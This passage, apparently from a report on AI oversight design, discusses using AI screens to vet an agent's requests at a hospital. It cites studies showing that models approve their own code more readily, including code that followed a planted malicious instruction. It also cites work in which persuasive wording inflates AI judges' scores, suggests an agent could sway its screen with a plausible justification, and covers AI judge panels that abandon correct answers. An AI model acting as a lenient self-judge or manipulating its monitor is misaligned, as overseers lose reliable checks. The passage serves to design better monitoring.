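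The hospital should at least avoid asking the agent to screen its own request in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code or took actions and then rated the result. In a fresh conversation, their correctness ratings separated good code from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When a model rated its code in the same reply that produced it, the AUROC fell to 0.89. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction if the code appeared as its own earlier work. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, so a new conversation removes most of the problem.

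Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was strongest when a model judged what it had just written, and weak or absent when it judged examples written by others. They warn that a developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it checks its own work.

An equally capable screen is still open to persuasion, because it has to read the text it judges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language in solutions to maths problems raised AI judges' scores without making the solutions more correct, and combining techniques raised them further. Those judges were not looking for manipulation, so a screen instructed to be suspicious may resist better. But an agent could include a plausible justification for its urgent tone, and a screen capable of understanding it might be persuaded by it.

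Several screens may correct each other's errors if they differ. Carro and colleagues ran panels of seven AI judges who read a debate and then discussed it. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer less often than a wrong one (11.1% against 27.8%). Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64% but did not improve the accuracy of the panels of copies. The mixed panels also included some stronger models and gave the judges different personas, so the variety of models may not fully explain the difference.

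Requiring panels of three copies of a model to reach consensus cut accuracy from 49% to 44%, mostly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the correct answer during discussion. A hospital that uses several models should collect their verdicts separately and show the manager any disagreement. If one of three screens flags the $100,000 limit, its reason may be a fact the other two missed.
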